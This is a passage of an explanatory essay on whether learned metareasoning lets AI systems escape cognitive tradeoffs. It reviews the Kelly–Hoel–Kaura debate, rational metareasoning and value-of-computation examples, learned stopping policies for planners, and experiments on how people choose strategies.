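# Whether learned metareasoning lets AI systems escape fixed cognitive tradeoffs

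## What is a cognitive tradeoff, and what would it mean to escape one?

A cognitive tradeoff is a conflict between two useful properties of a thinking system, in which improving one worsens the other. Deciding faster usually means deciding less accurately. Trying new options (exploring) takes time away from using the best option found so far (exploiting). A learner that memorizes its examples too closely may do badly on new ones. *Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition* (Del Giudice and Crespi, 2018) argues that such conflicts arise in every system that has a function, whether it evolved or was engineered.

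Metareasoning means deciding which computations to perform, and when to stop and act. A student who skips a hard exam question and returns to it later is metareasoning, and so is a chess program that spends longer on a critical move. In learned metareasoning, a system makes these decisions using a policy (a rule for choosing what to do) that it learned in training, rather than one written by a programmer or set by a user. Some writers expect metareasoning to let AI systems escape tradeoffs that constrain human minds. Others hold that general ability always requires giving something up.

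### The dispute

*The AI Cargo Cult*, a 2017 *Wired* essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly (also published as *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*), disputes the expectation that AI will soon surpass people in every respect. Kelly argues that intelligence is a bundle of many abilities and can't be measured on a single scale. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do, though its other mental abilities are weak compared with ours. Kelly applies an engineer's maxim to minds: "You cannot optimize every dimension. You can only have tradeoffs." On this view, a mind built to do everything will be worse at each task than an agent built for that task. Kelly observes that two centuries of industry have produced machines that outrun and outlift people, but no single machine that beats an average person at every physical task.

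The neuroscientist Erik Hoel took up the argument in July 2017, in an essay now on Hoel's newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. Hoel starts from the "no free lunch" theorems, which concern performance across all possible problems, but doesn't rely on them because their assumptions limit where they apply. Hoel instead proposes a looser principle, that adapting a brain or a network to do one thing implicitly handicaps it at something else. Hoel compares the alternative to a "superorganism" fitter in every environment than any creature now living there. It would have to withstand more heat than deep-vent bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Nobody could build such an animal, though one can define it. Hoel adds that specialists, which give up some abilities to maximize others, would outcompete even a respectable generalist.

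This position is strongest when it rests on scarcity alone, as it does in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). A system that spreads finite energy over more tasks has less for each. Training on several tasks at once can help when the tasks share structure, but it can also cause "negative transfer", in which the tasks compete for the same capacity and performance falls. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry would fold proteins as well as a specialist.

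The reply that brought metareasoning into the dispute is a blog post signed Kaura, *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*. Kaura accepts that no mind can solve every problem, that not everything can be optimized at once, and that artificial systems will eventually meet tradeoffs of their own. Kaura's first argument is that human minds are nowhere near the limits. Evolution selected brains for reproduction and social life, under constraints such as energy supply and the width of the birth canal, so an artificial system could give up a great deal of "bio-specific" competence that it doesn't need. A reader's comment under Hoel's essay makes the same objection, that there may be a boundary at which every improvement comes at the expense of something else, but people could be far inside it.

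Kaura's second argument is about control. When human abilities conflict, people choose mental tools to suit the task, but Kaura calls this skill "very limited and inflexible" and notes that it barely extends to involuntary processes. If a better memory interferes with creativity, a person who wants to be more creative for an afternoon cannot turn memory down. An artificial system with designed or trained metareasoning might switch its modules and styles on and off as the situation required. Each setting's drawbacks would then last only while it was in use, which could make many tradeoffs "temporary in a way our cognitive tradeoffs could never be". Kaura claims only that this is possible, offers no working example, and admits that such skills would be hard to implement.

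The two sides are closer on this second point than they look. Kelly's own list of conceivable minds includes a "rapid, dynamic mind capable of changing the process of its cognition". Goldfeder and colleagues accept that a broad system could match the specialists if it recovered specialization internally, for example by routing each query to a specialized part of the model. They count this as a win for specialization, while Kaura would presumably call the same system a generalist with good metareasoning. Under either label, it remains an open question what resources the system needs to hold many specialized parts and choose among them, and how often it chooses the wrong one.

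In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, objected that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, the two argued that a brain can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real minds have finite amounts of all three, as Kelly had already argued in 2017. Both claims can be true, but metareasoning divides up limited resources, so only the claim about finite minds is relevant to it.

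In a note since added to the essay, Hoel concedes that individual agents now do very well across multiple tasks without the switching between modules that the essay had described, and expects AI that matches humans in generality within a lifetime. Hoel still maintains the broad principle and thinks "true superintelligence" is impossible. The concession weakens the principle more than Hoel allows, because the original essay had offered as "implicit proof" the difficulty of getting a network trained on one task to perform well on another. Hoel's view of the danger has changed more. In the EconTalk interview *Erik Hoel on the Threat to Humanity from AI*, Hoel argued for treating AI as an existential threat, and on September 15, 2026, published a post calling for a ban on "smart machines making smarter machines". None of this strictly contradicts the 2017 argument, since a machine can be dangerous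 without beating every specialist, as Kaura had pointed out.

### Three senses of escape

"Escaping a tradeoff" can mean several things. Some of the combinations of speed and accuracy that a system can reach are wasteful, because the system could be more accurate at the same speed. The rest form the tradeoff frontier, which is the set of best achievable combinations of two goods, where more of one means less of the other.

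The mildest sense of escape is *adjusting* the tradeoff, which means choosing a different point on the same frontier for each case. In the standard models of quick decisions, a decision-maker gathers noisy evidence until the total in favor of one answer reaches a threshold. A higher threshold gives the noise more time to average out, so answers are slower but more often right. Moving the threshold doesn't change the quality of the evidence, so the frontier stays where it was. Del Giudice and Crespi give the example of foraging animals, which often switch to slower and more careful search when they notice signs of predators. Kaura's "temporary" tradeoffs are escapes in this sense.

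*Shifting* the frontier means getting more of one good without losing any of the other. Del Giudice and Crespi describe how a change in a third property can make this possible. If a better diet supplies the brain with more energy, for instance, neurons may be able to transmit signals both faster and more accurately. Such a change can move the whole curve outward without altering its shape, or it can alter the shape so that each gain in one good requires a smaller loss of the other. Often the shift requires more of some other resource. Statisticians can fit many models that each follow the data too closely and then average the predictions, which reduces the errors due to chance and adds little systematic error, but takes more computation and memory. Other shifts require no extra resources. Del Giudice and Crespi note that engineers can sometimes make a poor design sturdier by rearranging the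 same components.

The third sense is *removing* the conflict, so that the two goods no longer compete at any setting. Some conflicts cannot be removed. A thermostat that responds more strongly to slow changes in temperature will amplify fast ones, and in feedback controllers of this kind the gain in stability at low frequencies exactly equals the loss at high ones. Methods that seem to remove a conflict also tend to sacrifice something else. Simple rules of thumb that use one or two cues can beat elaborate statistical methods when data are noisy, so they seem to remove the conflict between speed and accuracy. Del Giudice and Crespi argue that these rules sacrifice flexibility, because each works well only in the kind of environment it fits, and someone or something still has to select the right one.

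So it matters which sense of escape a claim about AI relies on. A larger model or a faster chip may shift a frontier without metareasoning. A system may also adjust very well from case to case and still face the same tradeoff within each case.

### Are human tradeoffs fixed?

People can adjust how they trade speed against accuracy, the most studied cognitive tradeoff, so Kaura's contrast between people and machines is wrong in this case to assume that people are largely stuck with their settings. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) reviews a century of experiments in which people moved along the curve when researchers gave them a reason to. The reason could be an instruction, a deadline or, in early work by the psychologist Paul Fitts, a table of payoffs. Under Fitts's "speed" conditions, a correct but slow answer lost half a point and a quick error lost only a tenth of a point. Under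 "accuracy" conditions, he swapped the penalties. Response times and error rates changed accordingly, even without verbal instructions.

*Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition* gives a typical example of the tradeoff between speed and accuracy. Thirty-two people judged which way a cloud of dots was drifting, with instructions for each block of trials to be either fast or accurate. When told to be fast, they took 650 milliseconds on average and were right 76.2% of the time. When told to be accurate, they took 832 milliseconds and were right 78.8% of the time. The gain of 2.6 percentage points for an extra 182 milliseconds is modest, but the same people changed how they balanced speed against accuracy when the instructions changed.

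People also adjust sensibly without any instruction, which is already a fairly good kind of metareasoning. Hurrying earns more reward per minute when trials follow one another quickly, despite the extra mistakes, but being careful earns more when there is a long wait after each answer, because there are fewer chances to answer. When the quality of the evidence is constant, one threshold maximizes the rate of reward, and Heitz cites several studies in which people came close to it, even when the best threshold changed between blocks of trials.

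This flexibility has limits, however. Heitz doubts that people can hold more than three distinct settings on instruction alone, and their response times tend to drift back toward their natural average. When the pace of the task is the only cue, even the most sensitive people may need 20 trials to adapt, and some people never do. Other tradeoffs seem to be built into tissue, where no momentary decision can change them. Del Giudice and Crespi cite a study of London taxi drivers, who must learn the layout of the whole city. The drivers had a larger mid-posterior hippocampus (a brain region involved in spatial memory) than bus drivers on fixed routes, but were worse at learning new spatial information.

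People can also shift their frontiers through practice. In *Dissociable mechanisms of speed-accuracy tradeoff during visual perceptual learning*, participants trained on a visual task over six sessions. Training changed both their accuracy and their response times, and throughout it they could still trade speed against accuracy when instructed.

Humans therefore differ from Kaura's imagined machine only in degree, in how finely and quickly they can adjust their tradeoffs and how many they can adjust at all. A defender of Kaura could fairly say that these differences are large. But the machine must be compared with people as they are, who do adjust their tradeoffs, and not with a mind stuck at one setting.

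Among most people, those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Kaura also uses this positive correlation against Hoel, as evidence that the mind is not made of opposed sliders, but Del Giudice and Crespi show why it is weak evidence. Suppose one person divides 10 units of some mental resource between two abilities, 4 to the first and 6 to the second, while another divides 20 units, 11 to the first and 9 to the second. The second person is better at both, yet each person can improve one ability only at the expense of the other. Differences in total resources between people can hide a tradeoff that holds strictly within each of them. Likewise, a large AI model does not escape a tradeoff just by beating a small one at everything.

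### Counting the gain

To test whether metareasoning helps, one needs a fair comparison. The natural rival is the *best fixed choice*, the one method or setting with the highest average result over all cases. (In research on algorithm selection this is the "single best solver".) The ceiling is the *best per-case choice*, the result if the best method were always picked for each case, also known as the "virtual best solver" or "oracle". Between them stands the *selector*, the component that picks a method, a model or an amount of computation for each case. Its gain over the best fixed choice is:

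gain = (best per-case choice − best fixed choice) − losses from wrong picks − cost of picking

The first term depends on the methods and the cases, and it is the most any selector can gain. The other two terms can quickly cancel out that gain. In a small example, half the cases are easy and half are hard. A fast method scores 10 on easy cases and 0 on hard ones, and a careful method scores 6 on both.

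| Policy | Easy cases | Hard cases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Always careful | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Best method for each case | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Selector that is right 80% of the time | 9.2 | 4.8 | 7 |

The best fixed choice is to be careful on every case, which averages 6 points. The best choice for each case averages 8, so a selector can add at most 2 points. Suppose the selector is right with probability *p* on either kind of case. It averages 10*p* + 6(1 − *p*), or 6 + 4*p*, on easy cases and 6*p* on hard ones. The overall average is 3 + 5*p*, which exceeds 6 only if *p* is above 0.6. A selector that tosses a coin averages 5.5, which is worse than always being careful. If selecting lowers the score by half a point per case, the selector must be right more than 70% of the time to come out ahead. If it lowers the score by 2 points, even a perfect selector gains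 nothing.

The table also shows how adjusting can turn into shifting, if we treat the scores on easy and hard cases as the two goods. One fixed method scores 10 on easy cases and 0 on hard ones, while the careful method scores 6 on both, which is a small version of the conflict between specialists and generalists. A perfect selector scores 10 on easy cases and 6 on hard ones, so it matches or beats both methods on each good, although neither method has improved. This is the best case for Kaura's idea. The 80% selector beats the careful method on average but does worse on hard cases, scoring 4.8 against 6. If the hard cases are the ones where failure is dangerous, the higher average may not make up for that loss.

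A selector's value depends on which mistakes it makes as well as how often it makes them. Sending an easy case to the careful method wastes 4 points, while sending a hard case to the fast method loses 6. If the selector makes only the first mistake, and choosing a method uses no points, it can never do worse than using the careful method on every case. If it makes only the second, it must choose correctly more than two-thirds of the time to do better than that.

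The gain from selecting a method for each case also depends on the mix of cases. With 95% easy cases, always using the fast method earns 9.5 points and perfect selection earns 9.8, so selection can add at most 0.3 points. The maximum gain is largest, at 2.4 points, when 60% of the cases are easy and the two fixed methods tie.

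## How can a system work out whether more thinking is worth its cost?

A selector can choose well only if it can estimate what each method will achieve before running it. This is difficult when the choice is between thinking longer and acting now, because the surest way to learn a calculation's result is to run it. Rational metareasoning applies decision theory to this problem. It treats each calculation as an action and weighs the time and computation it uses against how much it is likely to improve the final decision.

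According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), J. E. Matheson and the statistician I. J. Good independently arrived at the idea of calculating whether more thinking is worthwhile in 1968. Matheson adapted information value theory, which measures the value of learning a fact before making a decision, while Good wanted a way to control a chess program's search. Good also distinguished "Type I" rationality, which follows the axioms of decision theory regardless of the resources inference uses, from "Type II" rationality, which takes those resources into account. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) distinguishes classical decision theory, which specifies the action an agent should take in the world, from rational metareasoning, which specifies the computations it should run to decide.

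### The value of a computation

The value of computation is the expected improvement in a decision from one more computation, minus the cost of that computation:

value of computation = expected value of the best action after the computation − value of the best action now − cost

Suppose a system must choose between action A, worth 5 points, and action B, worth either 0 or 8 points with equal chance. B is worth 4 points on average, so a system that acts at once should choose A and earn 5. If a calculation could first reveal B's true value, the system would choose B and earn 8 half the time, and choose A and earn 5 the other half. It would then earn 6.5 points on average, 1.5 more than by acting at once. The calculation is therefore worth doing if the time and computing power it uses are worth less than 1.5 points.

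All of this gain comes from cases where the system changes its choice. If A were worth 9 points, nothing the system learned about B could affect the choice, and even a very quick calculation would be a waste. The time and other resources that thinking uses matter just as much. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes a piece of Bayesian lore, sometimes named after Good, that free information can only help a decision-maker. If that is right, a rational system has a reason to stop thinking only when more thinking would use time or other resources.

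*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) describes a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. A computer assistant must recommend whether to put her on a mechanical ventilator. If she is in respiratory failure, delay could lead to cardiac arrest. If she isn't, the ventilator could mean a long hospital stay and a high risk of pneumonia. The values of the possible outcomes determine how probable respiratory failure must be for ventilation to be the better choice.

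The assistant estimates this probability from a network of 37 linked medical variables. Its method calculates an upper and a lower bound, which get closer together as it runs. On a computer of the time, the gap between them halved about every 36 seconds. Solving all 144 parts of the problem, at 12 seconds each, would take nearly half an hour, but the exact answer is rarely necessary. Once both bounds are on the same side of the threshold, further calculation cannot change the recommendation. Until then, the assistant can estimate how likely another minute is to move its best guess across the threshold, and compare the benefit with the harm of waiting. Horvitz and colleagues found in sample cases that the best guess could cross the threshold well before the calculation was complete.

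### Looking one step ahead

Most problems allow far too many sequences of computations for a system to compare them all. As a shortcut, *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) values each computation as if it were the last one before the system acts. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 1990) gives the procedure for a game-playing program. The program keeps running the computation with the highest expected net value until none has a positive value, then makes the move that looks best.

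This worked well in the board game Othello. Russell's program played against alpha-beta search, the standard method, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. Both programs used the same function to score positions. When alpha-beta searched six moves deep, Russell's program won six games and lost two, and examined about 76,000 positions compared with alpha-beta's 4.6 million. Eight games are too few to measure playing strength precisely. The position counts also leave out the time Russell's program took to decide which positions to examine, but it could take about sixty times as long per position as alpha-beta without being slower overall.

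Even so, Russell and Wefald called the one-step assumption "untenable in general", and a small example shows why. Suppose A is worth 6.5 points and B is the sum of two unknown parts, each worth 0 or 4 with equal chance. B is worth 4 on average, so the system currently prefers A. If it learns that one part is 4, B's expected value rises only to 6, because the other part still averages 2. If that part is 0, B's expected value falls to 2. The system chooses A either way, so learning one part gains nothing. If it learns both parts, there is a one-in-four chance that B turns out to be worth 8, which is 1.5 more than A, so the average gain is 0.375. A system that looks only one step ahead will miss this gain, because the first step has no expected benefit on its own.

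*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2018) describes a more realistic problem in which the same thing happens. An emergency manager has to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado, and can run slow weather simulations of the damage to each one. Evacuating a city costs 1 unit, and failing to evacuate a badly hit city costs 20. Each city starts with a 10% estimated chance of serious damage, so leaving people in place has an expected cost of 2 units and the manager should evacuate. One reassuring simulation lowers the estimate to 5%. The expected cost of staying is then 1 unit, the same as evacuating, so a one-step rule gives the first simulation no value. A second reassuring simulation lowers the estimate to about 3.3% and the expected cost to 0.67, which makes staying cheaper than evacuating.

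Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the one-step rule recommends another computation, the best possible policy would also continue, so the rule can stop too early but never too late. The rule is optimal if each computation improves the decision by less than the one before. It can stop too early when several pieces of evidence are useful only together, and these are often the problems where careful thought helps most.

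### Thinking as a sequence of decisions

The repair is to plan the thinking itself. As *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) explains, choosing a strategy for one problem doesn't affect the next problem, but in planning each computation changes what the system knows, and so changes what later computations are worth. Mathematicians model such chains of decisions as Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states by taking actions and collects rewards on the way. A *metalevel* decision process applies this model to the agent's own reasoning. In Hay and colleagues' version it has four parts:

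- The states are the agent's beliefs, as fixed by the results of its computations so far.
- The actions are the available computations, plus one action that stops the thinking and acts.
- The transitions give the probability of each result of a computation, and so of each new belief.
- The reward is −*c* for every computation, where *c* is its cost. On stopping, it is the expected value of the action that then looks best.

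The total reward of a policy is therefore the expected value of its final choice minus *c* times the expected number of computations. Working backwards from the states in which nothing remains to be learned gives the best policy. In the two-part example, where learning each part deducts 0.2 points, the calculation goes as follows.

| What the system knows about B | Value of acting now | Value of learning another part | Best choice |
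|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.5 | 6.575 | Learn a part |
| One part is 4 | 6.5 | 7.05 | Learn the other part |
| One part is 0 | 6.5 | 6.3 | Stop and choose A |

If the first part is 4, the second has an even chance of bringing B to 8 points, so the expected score from learning it is (8 + 6.5)/2 − 0.2, or 7.05. If the first part is 0, B can't beat A, so the system does best to stop thinking and take A's 6.5 points. Both results are equally likely, so the expected score from learning the first part is (7.05 + 6.5)/2 − 0.2, or 6.575, slightly more than the 6.5 from choosing A at once.

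This result depends on the option of stopping midway. The policy runs 1.5 computations on average and gives up 0.3 points to gain 0.375. A system that committed in advance to learning both parts would give up 0.4 points, which is more than it would gain.

Hay and colleagues also found limits on how many computations the best policy performs. The expected number can't exceed the gain from knowing everything divided by the cost of one computation. In one example, a system chooses between an option with a known chance of success and one whose chance could be anything from 0 to 1. If each simulated trial costs 0.01 of the prize, the best policy never runs more than 22 trials.

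Some problems have no such ceiling. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and the other succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with both rates equally likely. Only the difference between the second option's simulated successes and failures matters. Whenever the two counts are equal, the agent is back where it started, so if the first simulation was worth running, the next one is too. An unlucky agent can rationally put more computation into a decision than the decision is worth, because it can't recover the computation it has already used.

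These results also show that metareasoning differs from the exploration-exploitation problem. Many game programs choose which moves to simulate using methods from "bandit" problems, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines while paying for every pull. The gambler has reason to avoid machines that look bad. But simulating a bad move usually takes as much computation as simulating a good one, and it loses nothing in the real game. Hay and colleagues point out that bandit methods therefore simulate unpromising moves too rarely, and that they also have no rule for when to stop.

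They proposed an alternative "blinkered" policy, which plans any number of computations ahead but assumes they will all concern a single option. It would solve the two-part example, since both unknowns belong to B. In simulated choices among 25 options, it clearly beat the other policies, while the one-step rule soon got stuck in positions where no single computation could change its choice.

Hay and colleagues used upper limits on the value of simulating each move in the board game Go, where the probabilities needed for a full calculation aren't available. They added a rule based on these limits to a strong program for 9×9 boards and let it save unused simulations for later turns. The modified program won up to 64% of its games against the same program with its usual bandit method. Its advantage was largest with a moderate number of simulations per move. Stopping early led to poor moves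 when there were very few simulations, and saving them helped little when there were very many.

### Learning which computations to run

Working backwards through every possible belief soon becomes impractical. Callaway and colleagues could do it for decision trees two or three levels high, but larger trees would have taken well over six hours. Their alternative, Bayesian metalevel policy search, is a form of learned metareasoning. It estimates the value of a computation from a few quantities that are easier to calculate than the exact value, and learns from experience how to combine them.

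The method rests on the observation that the benefit of continuing to think, before costs, lies between two limits. It is at least the benefit of running one computation and then acting, and at most the benefit of knowing everything. The one-step rule uses the lower limit, which is why it stops too early. The upper limit is too optimistic when there are many unknowns, because no sensible system would investigate all of them. Callaway and colleagues therefore added a third quantity, the benefit of knowing everything relevant to the computation under consideration. For a tornado simulation, this means knowing the true risk to one city. The estimate is then:

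estimated value = *w*₁ × (benefit of one computation) + *w*₂ × (benefit of knowing everything) + *w*₃ × (benefit of knowing everything relevant) − *w*₄ × (cost of one computation)

The first three weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The fourth is at least 1, because running one computation may commit the system to running more. At each step, the system calculates the estimate for every available computation and runs the one with the highest estimate. It stops when no estimate is positive.

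In the two-part example, the benefit of one computation is 0 and the benefit of knowing everything is 0.375. If *w*₂ is 1 and *w*₄ is 1.5, the estimate at the start is 0.375 − 1.5 × 0.2, or 0.075, which happens to equal the exact value. If the first part turns out to be 4, the estimate rises to 0.45 and the system continues. If it is 0, the estimate falls to −0.3 and the system stops. With these weights, the simple formula makes the same choices as the best policy.

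To find good weights, the algorithm tests one set on many simulated problems and records the average reward minus a penalty for thinking. Bayesian optimization, a statistical technique, then uses the results so far to choose the next set. Only three numbers need tuning because the first three weights must add up to 1. In one set of tests, ten rounds of 1,000 simulated problems were enough.

Callaway and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of problem. In the simplest, an agent gathers evidence about a yes-or-no question and chooses when to answer. The learned policy scored at most 5.2% below the best possible score, and on average 20.3% above the one-step rule. The weights that best fitted the exact values depended on the penalty for gathering evidence. When the penalty was very small, the benefit of knowing everything counted most. When it was large, only the one-step benefit mattered,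 because a system that can do only one computation has no reason to consider later ones.

The other problems were choosing among two to five options with unknown chances of success, and planning a route through a tree of hidden gains and losses. The table gives average scores after subtracting a penalty for thinking. The planning scores are per action.

| Policy | Choosing among options | Planning in trees |
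|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.660 | Too slow to compute for larger trees |
| Learned weights | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Blinkered | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| One step ahead | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Deep Q-network | 0.58 | Not tested |
| Always think as long as allowed | 0.20 | −1.740 |

A deep Q-network, a neural network that learns the value of each action by trial and error, scored lower than the method with three free weights, despite training on more than five times as many problems. The blinkered policy did slightly better when choosing among options, where its assumption holds, but worse in planning, where one hidden reward can affect several routes.

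These are strong results, but the tests leave out the most natural rival, a fixed and well-chosen number of computations. Thinking for as long as allowed is one fixed choice, and a very bad one when thinking is heavily penalized. Without a comparison to the best fixed choice, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from adapting to each case and how much from not overthinking.

The tornado problem comes closer to a fair test, and it also counts the time spent on metareasoning. Horvitz and Breese (1990) stressed in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* that the time a system spends deciding how to think leaves it less time to think. Callaway and colleagues gave the manager 24 hours and compared the learned policy with one that spread simulations evenly over the cities. Each simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours, while choosing which one to run took 1 to 3 milliseconds.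 Even when they assumed a cautious 3.6 seconds per choice, metareasoning reduced the number of simulations by at most one, and the learned policy made better evacuation decisions. Its advantage was larger with 30 cities than with 10. The comparison leaves out the time spent training the weights, which is reasonable if the manager reuses them for many storms.

### Planners that learn when to stop

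Callaway and colleagues' agent chooses each computation individually. Many practical planners are instead *anytime* algorithms, which have a plan ready whenever an outside process interrupts them and tend to produce better plans the longer they run. For these planners, the metareasoner needs a *performance profile*, a prediction of how good the plan will be after a given amount of time.

Profiles vary from problem to problem, and progress often comes in jumps. A planner may refine one route for a long time with little benefit, then find a much better one. In *Stop! Planner Time*, Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2024) trained a deep Q-network to handle this variation. At each step, the network receives a few measures of the planner's progress, facts about the problem and the penalty for thinking time. It then either stops the planner and executes the current plan or lets planning continue. If planning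 continues, the network also sets how strongly the planner should favor quick, rough solutions over better ones that take longer to find.

The network learns when to stop planning by trial and error. The system draws a random problem, runs the planner until the network stops it, and simulates the resulting plan to estimate its cost. The network then learns from the total cost of thinking and acting. This builds up an implicit performance profile without needing an exact measure of the current plan's quality during planning.

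Budd and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 new problems in each of two simulated worlds, one where a vessel searches for treasure on the sea floor and one where a car drives around a racetrack with controls that sometimes fail. They compared it with two other versions. The first measured the quality of the plan accurately at every step, but this raised the cost of thinking by 50% to 100%, and in the treasure world it learned to always stop very early. The second used a quick but rough estimate of quality and also tended to stop too soon. The full method had lower total costs than both versions in both worlds.

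The network also adjusted the tradeoff between speed and quality to each problem. When the penalty for thinking was high, it stopped earlier and used settings that found a rough plan sooner. The comparison didn't include a version with a tuned, fixed stopping time, so the gain over the best fixed choice is again unclear. The best evidence that adapting helped comes from a version that didn't receive the facts about the problem or the penalty for thinking. In the treasure world, it did worse than the versions that lacked only the progress measures or only the control over the planner's settings.

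### What has to be known beforehand

Each method needs some information before it can judge whether to think.

| Method | What people must supply | What the system learns or measures in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator assistant | Value of each outcome, harm from delay | How fast the bounds narrow |
| Othello program | A function that scores positions, cost of time | How much the best next move usually changes the score |
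| Exact metalevel policy | Probability of each result, cost of each computation | Nothing |
| Bayesian metalevel policy search | The same, plus which unknowns each computation concerns | The weights |
| Learned performance profiles | Cost of thinking, a default plan, useful measures of progress | How planning usually goes on problems of this kind |

Bayesian metalevel policy search needs an exact model of how each computation will change the system's beliefs. Callaway and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and Budd and colleagues consider such a model infeasible for a practical planner. Learned profiles use experience instead of the model, but that experience has to be relevant. Budd and colleagues drew their training and test problems from the same distribution, so we can't tell from their results when the network would stop on an unfamiliar kind of problem. Callaway and colleagues tested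 a mild change. They trained the tornado weights on 20 cities and used them successfully on 10 and 30.

In all of these methods, the researchers supplied the cost of time. Horvitz and colleagues derived it from the harm delay would do to the patient. Russell adjusted it until the Othello program played at least as well as its opponent, and Hay and colleagues chose a stopping threshold for Go by running trial games. Budd and colleagues gave the network the cost for each problem, in the same units as the cost of acting.

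Misjudging the cost of computation can undo otherwise perfect metareasoning. In the two-part example, a system that estimates the cost of a computation at 0.2 points expects to gain 0.075 by thinking. If the true cost is 0.3, the same policy does 0.075 worse on average than choosing A without thinking.

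## How do people and machines learn which strategy to use?

Planning every computation is demanding, even with the shortcuts described above. A simpler kind of metareasoning picks a complete strategy at the start and follows it to the end. For example, a shopper who decides to buy the cheapest brand needn't decide again how to think until the next purchase. This reduces the metalevel problem from a long chain of decisions to one choice from a short list, which the system can learn to make from ordinary experience. But the system may lose the option of stopping halfway when early results are discouraging, and that option made thinking worthwhile in the two-part example.

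### The adaptive decision maker

In 1988, John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson found that people choose among strategies fairly sensibly, and they named the idea in their 1993 book, *The Adaptive Decision Maker*. *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2017) describes the original experiment. Participants chose between gambles that paid from $0 to $9.99, depending on which of several outcomes occurred. An on-screen table hid the payoffs and probabilities, and participants had to click a cell to reveal its number.

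The clicks showed which strategy a person was using. People using the careful strategy multiply every payoff by its probability and add up the results, so they spend only 25% of their time on payoffs for the most probable outcome. People using a quick strategy look at the most probable outcome first, choose the gamble with the highest payoff for it, and consider other outcomes only to break ties, so they can spend up to 100% of their time on that outcome.

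Each participant saw ten problems of each of four types, mixed in random order. Some problems had a 15-second limit. In some, one outcome was much more probable than the rest, and in others the outcomes were about equally probable. People focused more on the most probable outcome when they were short of time and when the other outcomes hardly mattered. They received no feedback, so they must already have known roughly when each strategy works.

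It is hard to explain how people know which strategy to use. Comparing the costs and benefits of every strategy would usually take longer than running the most accurate one, and a person who first has to reason about how to reason may never start on the problem. Later theories therefore replaced the comparison with learning. In two of them, SSL and RELACS, people use a strategy more often after it has worked well. This kind of learner can find the best fixed choice for an environment but cannot choose differently for each problem. In a third theory, SCADS, people link strategies to types of problem, but they must already have a way to sort problems into useful types.

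### Predicting reward and running time

Lieder and Griffiths proposed that people learn to predict how well each strategy will do on the problem in front of them. Their model estimates the value of computation for a whole strategy:

estimated value of a strategy = predicted reward − (value of a unit of time × predicted running time)

Suppose a careful strategy should earn 10 points in three minutes and a quick one 7 points in one minute. If a minute is worth 1 point, the careful strategy is better, by 7 points to 6 after subtracting the value of the time. If a minute is worth 2 points, the quick one is better, by 5 to 4.

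The learner makes both predictions from features it can observe quickly, such as the number of options or the range of payoffs. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and revises the weights after each problem. It can also estimate the value of time from how quickly it has been earning rewards, so researchers don't have to supply that value as they did for the methods in the previous section.

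A learner that always picked the strategy with the highest estimate might never discover that a neglected strategy is better. The model avoids this with Thompson sampling. For each strategy, it randomly draws one set of weights from its current beliefs, then picks the strategy that looks best under those weights. When it has little experience of a strategy, the draws vary widely, so the strategy sometimes looks good enough to try again.

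### The sorting experiment

To test the model, Lieder and Griffiths chose two methods with opposite strengths for sorting a list of numbers. Cocktail sort passes back and forth along the list, swapping neighbors that are in the wrong order. It is fast when the list is short or nearly sorted, but very slow when the list is long and nearly in reverse order. Merge sort combines sorted pieces into longer ones, and takes about the same time whatever order the list starts in.

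Two pilot studies with 100 people each measured how long a person takes to do each step. At those speeds, sorting a fully reversed list of 64 numbers would take roughly 17 minutes with cocktail sort and 7 minutes with merge sort. If only one number were out of place, cocktail sort would take about a minute.

Another 100 people practiced both methods on 11 lists of up to 32 numbers. They then chose a method for each of 18 new lists, knowing they would have to sort one of the lists by the method they had chosen for it. The long lists had 49 to 64 numbers, so participants had to apply what they had learned to longer lists than any they had practiced on.

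| Type of list (six of each) | Better method | How often people chose merge sort |
|---|---|---|
| Long, nearly reversed | Merge sort | 82% |
| Long, nearly sorted | Cocktail sort | 30% |
| Short, nearly sorted | Cocktail sort | 27% |

83% of participants chose merge sort more often when it was the better method than when it was the worse one. The model did so in 70.5% of simulations, so more people adapted than it predicted. SSL and RELACS failed because cocktail sort had been faster on most of the practice lists, and a learner that tracks only average performance would keep choosing it. SCADS reached 59% when given categories tailored to the experiment, such as "long and inverted", and a reward that took time into account, but its other versions failed.

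On average, participants picked the better method for about 13.5 of the 18 lists. Someone who always chose cocktail sort, the best fixed choice, would have been right on 12. The gain is small, but counting right answers weights all mistakes equally, even though using cocktail sort on a long reversed list could waste ten minutes.

Lieder and Griffiths also removed parts of the model one at a time. The model no longer matched what people did when it lacked the features of each list or didn't weigh reward against time. In a simulation of the 1988 gambling experiment, the full model used quick strategies more often under time pressure and when one outcome dominated, as people had. SCADS settled on one strategy during training and kept using it.

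### Learning to think less, and more

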